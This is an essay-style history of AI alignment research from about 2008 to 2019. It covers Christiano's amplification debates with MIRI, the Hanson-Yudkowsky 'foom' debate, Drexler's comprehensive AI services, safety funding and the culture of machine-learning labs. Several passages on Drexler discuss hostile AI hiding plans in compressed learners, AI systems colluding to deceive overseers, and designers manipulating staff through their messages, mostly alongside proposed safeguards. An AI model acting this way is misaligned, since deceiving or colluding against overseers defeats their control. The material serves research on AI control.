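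Dai and Christiano had the same disagreement about philosophy. Dai feared that an AI might lead its users to false conclusions about what they value, or let other AIs do so. Christiano replied that an AI can be harmless in itself and still fail to protect its user from outside harm. His narrower definition makes the research problem more manageable but leaves some of Dai's concerns for others to solve.

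Christiano's largest concession concerned translation. A developer can train a model of how people rate translations, then search for the text with the highest predicted rating. The search may produce excellent translations, but this kind of optimisation also exploits mistakes in the model of people. Christiano wasn't sure that an aligned system could translate as efficiently without such a search. He wrote that this could well be an insurmountable obstruction, in which case his most ambitious goal was impossible.

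### How hard the problem is

In the 2019 interview, Christiano gave at least a one-in-three chance that people would solve the problem completely on paper, with no extra engineering needed. He thought MIRI's estimate was close to zero. In his experience, most problems about algorithms turn out to be either provably impossible or solvable within a hundred years, and he thought a few failed attempts were little evidence of which kind a problem is.

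A reader of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* had concluded from the same uncertainty that the optimists would stay optimistic until it was too late, because when a safety method makes little progress, people can't tell whether the problem is too hard, the method is wrong or they started too early. Another reader expected safe training to be far slower than Christiano hoped. He gave a 5% chance that developing an aligned AGI this way would take at most twice as long as developing an ordinary one, and a 60% chance that it would take at most 100 times as long. Neither he nor Christiano had much evidence for their numbers.

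MIRI often argued from evolution, as Soares had with his example of birth control. Christiano preferred to imagine people breeding an animal slightly smarter than themselves and selecting it for being friendly and docile. He thought that might well work. MIRI's researchers doubted that the animal would stay friendly if its intelligence or circumstances changed radically. Christiano didn't think it had to, because the animal would only need to help breed a slightly smarter generation, which would help with the next. So they were arguing about how suddenly AI would improve, as Yudkowsky and Steinhardt had in 2013.

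MIRI's defenders also wanted something they could analyse mathematically. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* objects that nobody had a formal model of human reasoning with which to show that amplification could work. According to the same essay, Christiano thought solving alignment for learning systems was more urgent and the right first step.

Christiano thought that most of the difficulties in his approach would also arise for an AI built on agent foundations. Work on self-modifying agents or decision theory therefore looked to him like "procrastinating on the key difficulties", unless MIRI planned to avoid large-scale machine learning altogether, which he thought would be a very serious handicap. He wasn't sure whether beating Google to AGI without large-scale machine learning was a more promising goal than settling P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science.

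Yudkowsky still thought amplification would work only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence. But he couldn't name a MIRI paper that would align an AGI either, and he considered having any idea that squarely addressed even one of the difficulties a large and unusual accomplishment. He recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

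## AI as a collection of services, 2008 to 2019

Christiano and his critics at MIRI disagreed about how to align a very capable AI, but they mostly had in mind one powerful system that people would have to trust. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, doubted that any one system would ever matter so much. He argued about this with Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

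### Many tools and a lot of content

Yudkowsky thought that a single project might find a few deep insights, and that its AI could then improve itself and be far ahead of everyone else within weeks or even hours. In Hanson's view, general ability comes from a great many tools and a large body of knowledge for them to work with. He thought that no team could produce all of this alone, so firms would buy, copy and share it, and none would get very far ahead.

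Hanson imagined a company that uses its tools only to make better tools, until it is good enough to take over one industry after another. The closest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart meant to use computer tools to build better ones, and he was right about how important they would be, but his laboratory didn't outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

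For similar reasons he admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed everyday knowledge into a database by hand. He agreed with them that a mind has to know a great deal. He also expected AIs that could share knowledge to beat any AI that had to work everything out for itself.

A simple model shows what the two men disagreed about. Let $L$ be the size of the leading project's lead. The lead helps the project to make further progress at a rate $g$, while rivals copy or buy their way through a fraction $c$ of it each year:

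$$\frac{dL}{dt} = (g - c)L$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that $g$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0.8. The lead then shrinks to about 40% of its original size in three years. If the AI takes over the research and $g$ rises to 5, the lead grows more than sixtyfold in one year. Hanson in effect expected copying to keep up, while Yudkowsky expected $g$ to jump.

Engelbart's case is only moderately good evidence for Hanson, because the researchers in his laboratory were still people, and the mouse didn't make them think much faster. The argument from content also depends on how a system acquires its content. If people have to type it in, no single project can gather enough. But a learned system can extract it from data, so a project with enough data and computers might gather a lot quickly.

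Hanson thought the first human-level machines were more likely to be emulations, scanned human brains running as software, than learned systems. But his view that progress would be spread across many firms doesn't depend on that. An economist at Econlib agreed that superintelligence would come gradually if it came at all, and was surprised that Hanson took the possibility seriously. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later and the money and effort had other uses in the meantime.

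### What Drexler had published by 2018

At Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his books on molecular nanotechnology, worked out a much more detailed picture of AI without a single agent in charge. In about 1990 he had described some ways of managing untrustworthy AI systems to Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky suggested that he write them up, which he did 25 years later in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015).

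Drexler assumed a difficult situation. AI can already improve AI rapidly, nobody can see how the systems work, companies will use them anyway, and nobody has solved the problem of controlling a superintelligent agent. He proposed to use the AI's talent for improving AI to make something smaller. People ask it to write the most compact program that can still learn well:

$$m^* = \arg\min_{m} \text{length}(m) \quad \text{such that } m \text{ passes the learning tests}$$

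MDL stands for "minimum description length". The smallest learner shouldn't contain any vocabulary, because vocabulary takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later. The right vocabulary also depends on whether its users speak English, Chinese or another language, which isn't known in advance. Detailed plans for acting in the world take up space too, so the learner shouldn't contain those either.

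People then train each copy of the learner on one subject. They restart it from a saved state for each task, so it doesn't accumulate knowledge about the outside world. One copy might become superhumanly good at designing hypersonic aircraft without learning anything about language or politics. People can then connect several of these copies through fixed interfaces, which Drexler called "service APIs".

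The proposal's weak point is that an untrusted AI does the compressing. Drexler considered that a hostile system might build its plans into parts the learner needs. He suggested going back to a version saved before the system became dangerous, and compressing at several points in its development. This works only if people can tell which version is early enough.

The Future of Humanity Institute emphasised the modular specialists when it announced the report, so that idea was public in 2015. But Drexler presented their use as a precaution for a dangerous period. He hadn't yet argued in print that AI would normally develop as services, or that people would have little use for a general agent.

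Drexler made that argument in a series of Google Docs released between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. He gave a talk on it at EA Global, a conference on effective altruism, in 2018, and published the collected documents as *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). By his own account, the drafts were widely read. Some of the published text must date from 2018 or later, because it discusses experiments from that year. So the idea of specialist systems was public before 2018, and people who had seen the drafts knew the general argument, but the full statement came afterwards. Drexler had the advantage of writing much of it after neural networks had taken over machine translation, which became his favourite example.

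### Research as a set of tasks

Drexler began by arguing that if AI gradually automates every task people do, it will gradually automate its own research and development, because that work also consists of tasks people do. By 2017 this had started in a small way. Programs could search for better network designs and training methods, although people still had to decide what the programs should search through.

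A standard formula shows how the gains build up. If AI does a fraction $a$ of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at the old speed, research goes

$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, 90% makes it ten times as fast, and 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Drexler therefore accepted that something like Good's intelligence explosion could happen, and he thought this was the most direct way to get there. But no machine has to rewrite itself. One program designs networks, another trains them and a third tests them, and people use the results to build better versions of all three.

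Drexler thought the usual picture of a self-improving machine relied too heavily on a comparison with people. People learn by doing, and use the same brain to learn a task and to perform it, but developers can separate the two in a machine. A self-driving car doesn't have to learn anything on the road. It can send its records to a central service, which trains a new version on the whole fleet's experience, tests it and sends it back to every car. A car that learned only from its own driving couldn't compete with a fleet of a thousand, which gathers experience a thousand times as fast and shares the cost of training.

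The last step in the model is a service that develops new services. Someone describes a task that no existing system can do, and development services work out what the person wants, suggest a design, then build, test and update the system. Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. His January 2019 slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), included the slogan that the C in CAIS does the work of the G in AGI. People can get a system for any task, even though no single system can do them all. The services could also build a general agent if someone asked for one.

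### Why a bounded task should be safer

Drexler used translation as an example of a task that needs broad knowledge but gives a system no reason to act in the world. An excellent translator has to know about chemistry, sport and human motives, but it only turns one piece of text into another and then stops. If developers train it to be quick as well as accurate, training discourages it from using computing time for anything else. Drexler wrote that well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". He therefore thought that strong optimisation for a narrow task would limit a system, just as optimising a car for racing leaves it unable to carry a busload of passengers.

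A very intelligent system can have finishing one page of translation as its only goal, which reverses the usual lesson of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Such a system would gain nothing from acquiring resources or preventing people from switching it off.

Drexler also discussed a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that people often cite to show that advanced AI must have a utility function. Under the theorem, an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as though it were maximising the average value of some utility function. Drexler pointed out that an agent that acts only once, or not at all, can't be inconsistent. A translation system can satisfy the theorem without caring about the future of the world.

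The argument is reasonable, but it depends on training producing what the developers optimised for, which Soares had doubted. A limit on computing time makes an elaborate hidden goal harder to accommodate, but it doesn't rule out one that needs little computation and helps the system to score well. Drexler relied more on how people would divide up the work.

### Designing a vacuum cleaner

Drexler's 2015 report includes a plan for an engineering system made of specialists, and in 2019 he added competing designers and critics. Suppose a company wants a quiet vacuum cleaner for offices. The work might go like this:

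1. A service that is good at conversation and sketches discusses the product with the company's staff.
2. Another service turns their wishes into a physical specification. It reports that the noise limit rules out the suction they asked for, and they settle for less.
3. Several design services, trained separately, propose machines. They can look up good designs from earlier projects in a catalogue.
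4. Testing services simulate each machine and measure its noise, heat and suction.
5. Critics, which score well by finding faults, look for anything the tests missed. One discovers that the battery overheats when the filter is clogged.
6. An explaining service shows the staff the remaining designs with their costs and risks, and they choose one.
7. A curator adds any design that is both new and good to the catalogue.

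The design services never communicate with the staff and don't need information about who they are. The catalogue lets the system as a whole learn from experience, but only about engineering.

How the company scores the designers is important. It could reward a designer for what happens after it sends a message $m$, which includes whatever the message persuades people to do. Or it could judge each design $d$ on how well the machine would work if the company built it:

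$$\max_m \mathbb{E}[\text{results} \mid \text{send } m] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_d \mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{build } d]$$

A system can gain by manipulating the staff if it is scored in the first way, but not the second, because the second score already assumes that they build the design. Amodei had made a similar suggestion to Yudkowsky in 2013. But Drexler acknowledged that competition might still favour systems whose messages people like, since customers choose which service to pay for.

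The critics guard against mistakes and also against deception. Suppose each critic has an 80% chance of noticing a hidden flaw. If three critics fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

$$0.2^3 = 0.8\%.$$

If they all have the same blind spot, it is still 20%. Christiano had met the same difficulty with copies of one model.

Drexler was more hopeful because developers could give the critics different training, information and objectives. Some AI safety researchers feared that superintelligent systems would infer that others like them existed, and cooperate to deceive people without communicating. Drexler replied that such systems would also infer that they might face judges and competitors unlike themselves, which would make deception risky. Each system would get only one move, couldn't see most of what the others did, and would start every task with no memory of the last.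 He concluded that using more untrusted systems could make the whole safer. That is plausible if the systems are different. Developers who train one expensive model and use copies of it for every role would lose most of the benefit.

### Whether an integrated agent would win

On 8 January 2019 Rohin Shah (2019), an AI safety researcher, posted a summary of the published report under the same title, *Reframing Superintelligence*. Four days later Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, published *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019). Ngo thought the ideas important but was sceptical about many of the conclusions. The report already included Drexler's replies to several objections he had heard while drafts were circulating.

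One objection is that a single integrated agent would be more capable than a collection of services, or cheaper to develop. Drexler replied that a general agent must do everything the services do, including understanding requests, designing and testing things, and correcting its mistakes. Combining these functions in one agent makes the system simpler to describe but no easier to build. He added that one service would coordinate the others and give the user a single point of contact, so the user might not notice the difference. He also pointed out that self-driving cars already combine separate parts for seeing and planning.

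Drexler defined his services as comprehensive, so an agent can't do anything outside their range, but it might do the same work better. Parts of an agent that train together can pass each other information in whatever form is useful, while separate services have to use an interface that someone specified. An engineer who understands both the motor and the customer may notice a solution that a specialist in only one of them would miss. If many good ideas depend on combining knowledge in this way, integration has a real advantage.

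Gwern made another version of the objection, arguing that firms will prefer agents because waiting for people is slow. Drexler agreed that people may hand over tactical decisions in a battle or a fast-moving market, where a second can matter. But he argued that strategy depends more on good judgement than on speed, and that a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people a choice of excellent options. He expected senior people to keep the final decision, partly because they like having authority. He is probably right about generals and chief executives. It is less clear whether people will keep control of the thousands of middling decisions a company makes every week, which are too minor for the chief executive and too numerous for anyone else to consider carefully.

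### Whether many services amount to one agent

Drexler had often heard people assume in informal discussions that a group of very capable AI agents would behave as a single agent. He called the case for this extraordinarily weak. Economists have no standard way to combine several agents' utility functions into one, and rational agents who interact can end up with a result that is worse for all of them. A customer can also ask one service to check another, which wouldn't make sense if the two were a single agent.

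Drexler showed that a collection of services doesn't have to become an agent, but he didn't claim that it never would. He expected some combinations of services to interact in harmful ways that nobody intended, and thought researchers would become familiar with this from small examples. He also wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He had already warned in 2015 that people could build a risky system from safe parts, because planning a circuit and planning a political strategy are similar in principle.

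Someone could also turn services into an agent on purpose, since Tallinn's short program for doing this with a tool would work just as well with them. Drexler thought ordinary customers would have little reason to want such an agent, since they could already get anything useful from the services. But he recognised that people might build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, and thought these posed particularly difficult problems. An owner who wants money and doesn't much care where it comes from has an obvious reason to prefer an agent that needs no instructions. Christiano's company that runs itself is an agent of this kind, and it is the clearest exception to the claim that general agents offer nothing special.

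### Specialists and general learners

The third main objection is that one general learner may be better than many specialists, because what it learns from one task helps with another. Some of Drexler's own evidence supports this. Google had trained a single network to translate 12 language pairs. It had 278 million adjustable numbers, no more than a network for a single pair, and it did nearly as well as the best single-pair networks. It also seemed to have learned to represent a sentence's meaning in a way that was largely independent of the language. Later versions covered more languages and outperformed the single-pair networks.

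Drexler answered that developers could let a system learn from almost anything and still use it, or a smaller system made from it, for one bounded task. The multilingual network, for example, had learned a great deal but only translated. He accepted that some important skills might require training through curiosity and imitation in environments like those people learn in, but he didn't think a system trained this way would also acquire a person's ambitions.

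This answer keeps the idea of bounded services but gives up some of the safety Drexler had hoped for in 2015. The specialist systems in that report were safe partly because of what they didn't know, since a system that designs aircraft but has never heard of politics can't plan a coup. A system that has read about everything could plan one, so people have to rely on its training to keep it on the task. Drexler had included task-focused training in 2015 as well, but safety now depended on it more. He thought translation showed that training could keep such a system on task, and left open how many other tasks were like translation.

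He also saw that broad skills bring risks even without a general agent. His example was XiaoIce, a chatbot whose developers trained it to form supportive emotional relationships with people and keep conversations going as long as possible. Its task is bounded because it only has to reply to messages, but someone may still spend far too much time talking to it.

### What people would do with the services

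Like Karnofsky, Drexler worried more about what people would do with advanced AI than about what it would choose to do, a question he thought was fairly tractable. AI services can help criminals and armies as well as companies, and can put large numbers of people out of work. They can also please their users while harming them. Automated research might bring these problems sooner than most people expected.

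Drexler didn't think that general agents would go away, either. Services that can build anything make it easier to build a dangerous agent, and so many people have dreamed of creating a general AI that he expected somebody to do it unless others actively prevented it. He hoped that very capable services would come first, so that people could use them to study the control problem and prepare defences strong enough to contain an agent that nobody could trust. The plan depends heavily on that order, since defenders need time to build and install what the services design. They might not have that time if the same advance made both the services and the agents possible.

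## Why few people worked this way before 2018

Drexler, Christiano and Steinhardt expected different things from advanced AI, but each started from methods that engineers already used. Few people combined this approach with an interest in keeping powerful systems under control. Almost everyone in machine learning expected AI systems to learn from data, but very few of them worked on control, and most of the best-known writing about control was about idealised agents.

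### People and money

There is a rough count of the paid jobs in alignment, but no record of everyone who argued about it on mailing lists and forums. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), by Sebastian Farquhar, adds up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, meaning the risk of human extinction or something about as bad.

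| Year | Estimated spending | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Almost all to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Growth at MIRI, and the first company researchers |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | More than 50 organisations, many with small grants |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (a loose forecast) | New university centres and company teams as well |

In 2014 the two institutes had roughly equal shares. The Future of Humanity Institute mostly studied strategy, and MIRI's technical agenda placed little emphasis on deep learning. So hardly anyone in the count had a paid job studying the safety of learned systems.

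Two years later, MIRI alone had seven research fellows and a budget as large as the whole field's in 2014. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived. Farquhar guessed that OpenAI and Google Brain each had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 safety researchers, for a total of four to seven at the three companies. MIRI had promised to spend half its research time on its machine-learning agenda. If it did, and if the company researchers all studied learned systems, then 7.5 to 10.5 people in these four groups were working on learned systems and 3.5 on agent foundations.

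The numbers are so small that a few people changing jobs could reverse the result. The budgets are less reliable than the head counts, because Farquhar assumed that a company researcher cost $300,000 a year. If someone moved from a badly paid non-profit job to OpenAI, the recorded spending on their work could rise about tenfold even if they did no more research.

Other evidence suggests that the balance had changed by 2017. In August of that year Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, wrote that MIRI relied on assumptions "that other groups are not exploring", a remark later quoted in the discussion thread *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*. The speaker in MIRI's 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* assumed that future AI would probably still rely heavily on something like deep learning. But Farquhar still considered MIRI's agenda the largest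 coherent research project, and wanted more senior AI researchers to take up *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The machine-learning approach can fairly be called a minority view among paid safety researchers in 2014, but not by the end of 2017.

The count also leaves out everyone who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for ordinary reasons. They probably outnumbered MIRI's staff even in 2014. Few people did such work out of concern about AI far more capable than the systems that existed then.

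### When neural networks looked weak

People who wrote about alignment between 2001 and 2008 had little reason to study neural networks. David Krueger, now a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, first heard a lecture on deep learning in 2009, as an undergraduate researcher in neuroscience. The lecture lasted five minutes and ended with the conventional wisdom that neural networks didn't work. The rest of machine learning looked to him like glorified statistics, and he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

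Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that in 2012 he took an online course by the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had just won the best-known image-recognition contest. Krueger was even more impressed by a network that wrote text one character at a time. The text rambled but included plausible invented words. Within an afternoon, he had cut his estimate of the time until advanced AI from a century to a couple of decades.

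Gwern later wrote that deep learning had been easy to predict for anyone who accepted the scaling hypothesis, but that the hypothesis had looked like a lunatic fringe theory. He asked whether everyone else had been wrong for good reasons, like the ancient Greeks who rejected the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun. The early texts mostly had good reasons for being wrong, but this is harder to say of MIRI's first technical agenda, which came out two years after Hinton's result.

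Even a firm belief in neural networks didn't lead people to work on their safety. Yoshua Bengio, who led the Montreal group that Krueger joined, had worked since 1986 on the hypothesis that a few simple principles, including learning, might explain intelligence. But he recalled in 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, that he had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. It seemed so distant that he and his colleagues imagined it would probably be quite different from their own systems, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms for it.

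Christiano had used the same connection between dates and methods to reach the opposite conclusion, because he gave extra weight to the possibility that advanced AI would arrive early. Someone who expected it in 2100 could reasonably think that a study of the networks of the time would be out of date by then. So most neural-network researchers mainly lacked a reason to think that their methods might produce advanced AI soon.

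### Expecting machine learning but working on theory

MIRI's choice of research didn't depend on expecting machine learning to fail. In 2013 Muehlhauser thought machine learning was probably the fastest route to general AI, while Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make the resulting system safe.

A simple calculation shows how someone can expect machine learning to win and still work on theory. Let $p$ be the chance that the first general AI comes from ordinary machine learning, and suppose that research helps only if it fits the AI that people actually build. In an online discussion in 2020, one participant suggested that a theorist who switched fields might for a long time be only 0.6 times as productive. Switching then makes sense if

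$$0.6\,p > 1 - p, \quad \text{that is, if } p > 0.625.$$

Now suppose the theorist also thinks that the safety problem is so much harder for machine learning that an hour's work on it achieves a tenth as much. The condition becomes

$$0.06\,p > 1 - p, \quad \text{that is, if } p > 0.94.$$

A theorist who was 90% sure that general AI would come from machine learning would therefore stay with theory. That choice depended more on the judgement about difficulty than on the forecast, and little evidence supported that judgement. As Christiano complained, hardly anybody had seriously tried to align learned systems, so there were few failures to learn from.

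MIRI also had practical reasons not to change course. In an earlier discussion, someone following recent neural-network results thought Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to bet against neural networks, and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach. Another person replied that MIRI had built its reputation among mathematicians and decision theorists. If it had told neural-network researchers which safety problems to work on, they would have had to trust its judgement, because it could offer few proofs or experiments. This second person also thought MIRI was betting that its unusual approach to AI would turn out to be much easier than the mainstream one, an outcome that looked increasingly unlikely but not impossible.

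This explains MIRI's behaviour after 2012 better than the weakness of neural networks does. But MIRI was small, and its choices dominated the field only because so few machine-learning researchers were working on the problem.

### The Montreal laboratory

Few people worked this way partly because those who worried about AI had mostly gone into other subjects. In published calls with Karnofsky in 2011, Jaan Tallinn said that AI developers, judging by his conversations with them, "aren't necessarily aware of these issues". Krueger believes he was the second person to enter AI research largely because he was worried about human extinction.

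When Krueger arrived in Montreal in 2013 to start a master's degree, he expected that the experts would have good reasons not to worry, be looking forward to the day AI replaced humanity, or not have thought about it. He found that a few were looking forward to it, but most hadn't thought about it. Over drinks, a labmate asked what people expected to happen after superhuman AI. Krueger said that it would eat the Earth and that what came after that was hard to predict. Everyone looked at him as if he was crazy, though this may have been partly because of how he put it.

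The argument became public after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. Bengio said people had been reading too much science fiction. He played down the danger on Canadian radio and sent his research group the interview, along with an article criticising the open letter on research priorities. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, though not entirely. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 by Krueger and 11 by Bengio. In person, Bengio argued that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent.

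Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, but his support made less difference than one might expect. According to Krueger's *Diary of a Doomer*, deep-learning researchers dismissed him as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning. Andrew Ng, another well-known researcher, compared worrying about AI's dangers to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Bengio soon softened his view and accepted that a few people should think about the problem. By 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the first safety workshop at a major machine-learning conference had made the subject more respectable. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and then tell him about their work on computer vision.

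Krueger told the parliamentary committee that extinction had been "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. This is one man's memory of events from years before, and he was asking the committee to help stop the development of superintelligence. His own career also weakens the strongest version of the claim, since he argued with his supervisor in front of the whole group and still became a professor in the same city. But he was unusually persistent, and researchers who kept quiet to protect their careers would have left no record of doing so.

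Bengio agrees with Krueger that he didn't take the risk seriously enough, and he suspects the reason was partly psychological. People find it painful to think that work they are proud of might be destructive, so they look for reassuring arguments. But he also writes that he thought it was good that some people studied AI safety, which sounds more like indifference than hostility.

Embarrassment also affected people outside the laboratories. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* describes how its writer began following the Singularity Institute in 2006 and took the institute's ideas seriously, but hesitated to mention it because people associated the word "singularity" with madness.

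Stigma helps explain why machine-learning researchers avoided the subject of superintelligence, but not why MIRI's researchers avoided machine learning. The stigma was also fairly specific to superintelligence. Researchers didn't mind hearing that their systems failed, and when Amodei and colleagues wrote about failures without mentioning superintelligence, even a critic like Etzioni approved.

### How to talk to an academic

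Steinhardt had recommended almost exactly this approach two years earlier. On 21 January 2014 he and Muehlhauser discussed why MIRI struggled to interest other researchers, and MIRI (2014) published a summary. Muehlhauser blamed what he called inferential distance, meaning that researchers hadn't yet followed the many steps of the argument. They would tell him that human-level AI was 300 years away, and when he asked whether they had read anything on the question, they said they just thought it was far off. Steinhardt thought the bigger obstacles were culture and communication.

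Steinhardt thought safety was very important, but he didn't share all of MIRI's beliefs, and he disagreed with some of the first claims he saw on its website. He advised MIRI to start its argument with poorly engineered systems that had already caused harm, then point out that people were relying more and more on autonomous systems, and conclude that somebody had to find out how to prevent unacceptable errors. This argument doesn't require a belief in self-improving superintelligence.

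Muehlhauser once drafted a paper along these lines, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs". Some people were unenthusiastic because they feared it would attract researchers to problems barely worth solving. He saw something similar at MIRI's workshops, where people who treated a question as an interesting logic puzzle could work all day close to the important problem without contributing to it. Nearly all the progress came from people who kept asking how an AI would use the result.

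They also disagreed about how to solve hard problems. Steinhardt wanted a sliding scale of problems, from the systems of 2014 to those of a few decades later, so that researchers could solve the easier versions first. Muehlhauser replied that a self-improving AI might be a different kind of problem from a self-driving car, because people can't keep testing the AI, turning it off and adjusting it. Steinhardt accepted that the easy and hard versions might need entirely different work, but still thought the scale was the better way to make progress.

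The style of MIRI's writing was also an issue. Steinhardt found much of what Yudkowsky wrote unclear and too long. Muehlhauser had raised this with Yudkowsky, and found that they had different ideas of clarity. Muehlhauser's posts might give readers a well-organised overview of the concepts, whereas Yudkowsky wanted readers to feel strongly that the conclusion was true. Steinhardt called that evangelism, and thought it had drawn many people to LessWrong but suited sceptical academics badly.

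At a meeting in October 2013, the two sides had already disagreed about how much work a problem needed before academics could take it on. According to MIRI's summary, Steinhardt and Amodei thought it was enough to describe a problem in English and let academics formalise it. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to solve 50% to 80% of a problem before handing it to anyone.

The warm reception of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests that Steinhardt was right about what would interest researchers. It doesn't show that Muehlhauser's colleagues were wrong to fear that the work would be of little value, because a problem can be popular without being important. It was also still early in January 2014, when Steinhardt's own list of research topics began with formal specification and better ways to verify programs. He agreed that tools for understanding learned models would help, but only after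 Muehlhauser raised the subject.

Better writing would not have settled disagreements about which research was relevant, either. Muehlhauser wondered how to interest AI researchers in decision theory. Steinhardt said he didn't know how to convince them that it was relevant, because he didn't think it was likely to be.

### What a funder concluded

By 2017, much more money depended on which approach funders chose to support. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and began to increase its giving considerably. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published an assessment of MIRI's theoretical research on highly reliable agent design. This research aims for a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions.

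He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for this research, but no version satisfied them. He instead gave a simple argument, close to Soares's argument for theory. He argued that unless people understand how an advanced AI should reason, they will probably make many mistakes in designing it, and even minor ones could be catastrophic.

Dewey agreed with much of this but doubted that the theory would apply to the systems people would build. He knew of nobody who had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to find or fix a fault in a real one. If the theory matured while people did little other alignment research, he thought it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping to build aligned AI. He halved this to 10% because he thought other research would probably make the theory unnecessary. The alternative he had in mind, which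 drew heavily on Christiano, was to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

Soares replied that some decisions look small at the time but turn out to be very hard to undo. In the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that choice was still causing security holes decades later. He also said he didn't expect most design flaws to end in catastrophe. He thought it more likely that the system wouldn't work, or that its developers would see it was misaligned and not know how to fix it.

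Dewey's assessment also provides some evidence about the clash of cultures. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer-science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and its own technical advisers read them too. Most of these readers were unimpressed. Dewey considered whether MIRI's unfamiliar style had simply put them off, but they had described the papers accurately, and a few admired parts of them. AI researchers also weren't ignoring all of MIRI's work, since some at Berkeley had taken up other topics of MIRI's, such as how to build a system that accepts correction. This made Dewey doubt that style was the explanation, but he was less sure because he thought MIRI's decision theory was very good philosophy, and most professional philosophers had ignored it too.

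The reviews are better evidence than impressions from conferences, although there were only eight outside reviewers and Open Philanthropy chose them. The reviews suggest that many machine-learning researchers who understood agent foundations still didn't find it useful. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022), Rice and Manheim still called agent foundations one of the most controversial approaches to AI safety.

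Dewey nevertheless wanted MIRI to continue at about its current size, because its research might turn out to matter and few others would do it. MIRI could have used more money, while in his experience most other technical safety work needed a lot of his staff's time as well as money. In the same year, according to *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, Amodei thought there were many more promising research directions than researchers, so what got explored depended heavily on what the researchers happened to find interesting.

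### If a group had started in 2010

If the field lacked people, an earlier start might have helped. In the 2020 discussion, one participant asked whether a small organisation that tried to align larger versions of the best AI systems of about 2010 would have achieved more than MIRI. Early results might have attracted money and talent, which the group could have moved to deep learning once it began to outperform other methods. Or the group might have stuck with the methods of 2010 and become a laughing stock by 2015.

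Neural networks were still a fringe interest in 2010, so the group would probably have studied other kinds of learned system, and its tools for inspecting them would mostly have become useless. But some old results did last. Neural speech recognisers failed on unfamiliar data just as the older name-labelling program had, and Russell's group was still building on inverse reinforcement learning 18 years after he proposed it. These results are about how what a system trains on relates to what it does afterwards, so they don't depend much on what is inside the system. The group's problems and tests would therefore probably have stayed useful for longer than its solutions.

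MIRI's best problems also remained useful outside their original setting, since DeepMind turned the shutdown problem into one of its gridworlds. The imagined group's main advantage would have been its staff. Five people who understood both machine learning and the reasons to worry about it would have been about as many as DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain had in total at the end of 2016. They might have been slow to change methods, but most of the field had to change after 2012, and few people mocked researchers for having used the older methods.

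The same participant also mentioned Drexler. When government money arrived for nanotechnology, established scientists pushed him out of the field he had founded and spent the money on ordinary materials science. This was a smaller danger for AI safety in 2010 because there was so little money in it.

Another participant suggested that the group could have built datasets. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in the contest that Hinton's group won, existed before the network that made it famous. Nearly every approach to alignment needs a way to predict what people want, but this participant had found only two datasets for that purpose by 2020. A group in 2010 could have started collecting one without knowing which learning method would work best.

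## What later research took from these writers, 2017 to 2026

A machine meant to predict what people want has to learn from a record of their judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to collect such a record with little human effort. The team of six, which included Dario Amodei and Shane Legg, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Researchers now call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and companies use it to turn language models into assistants.

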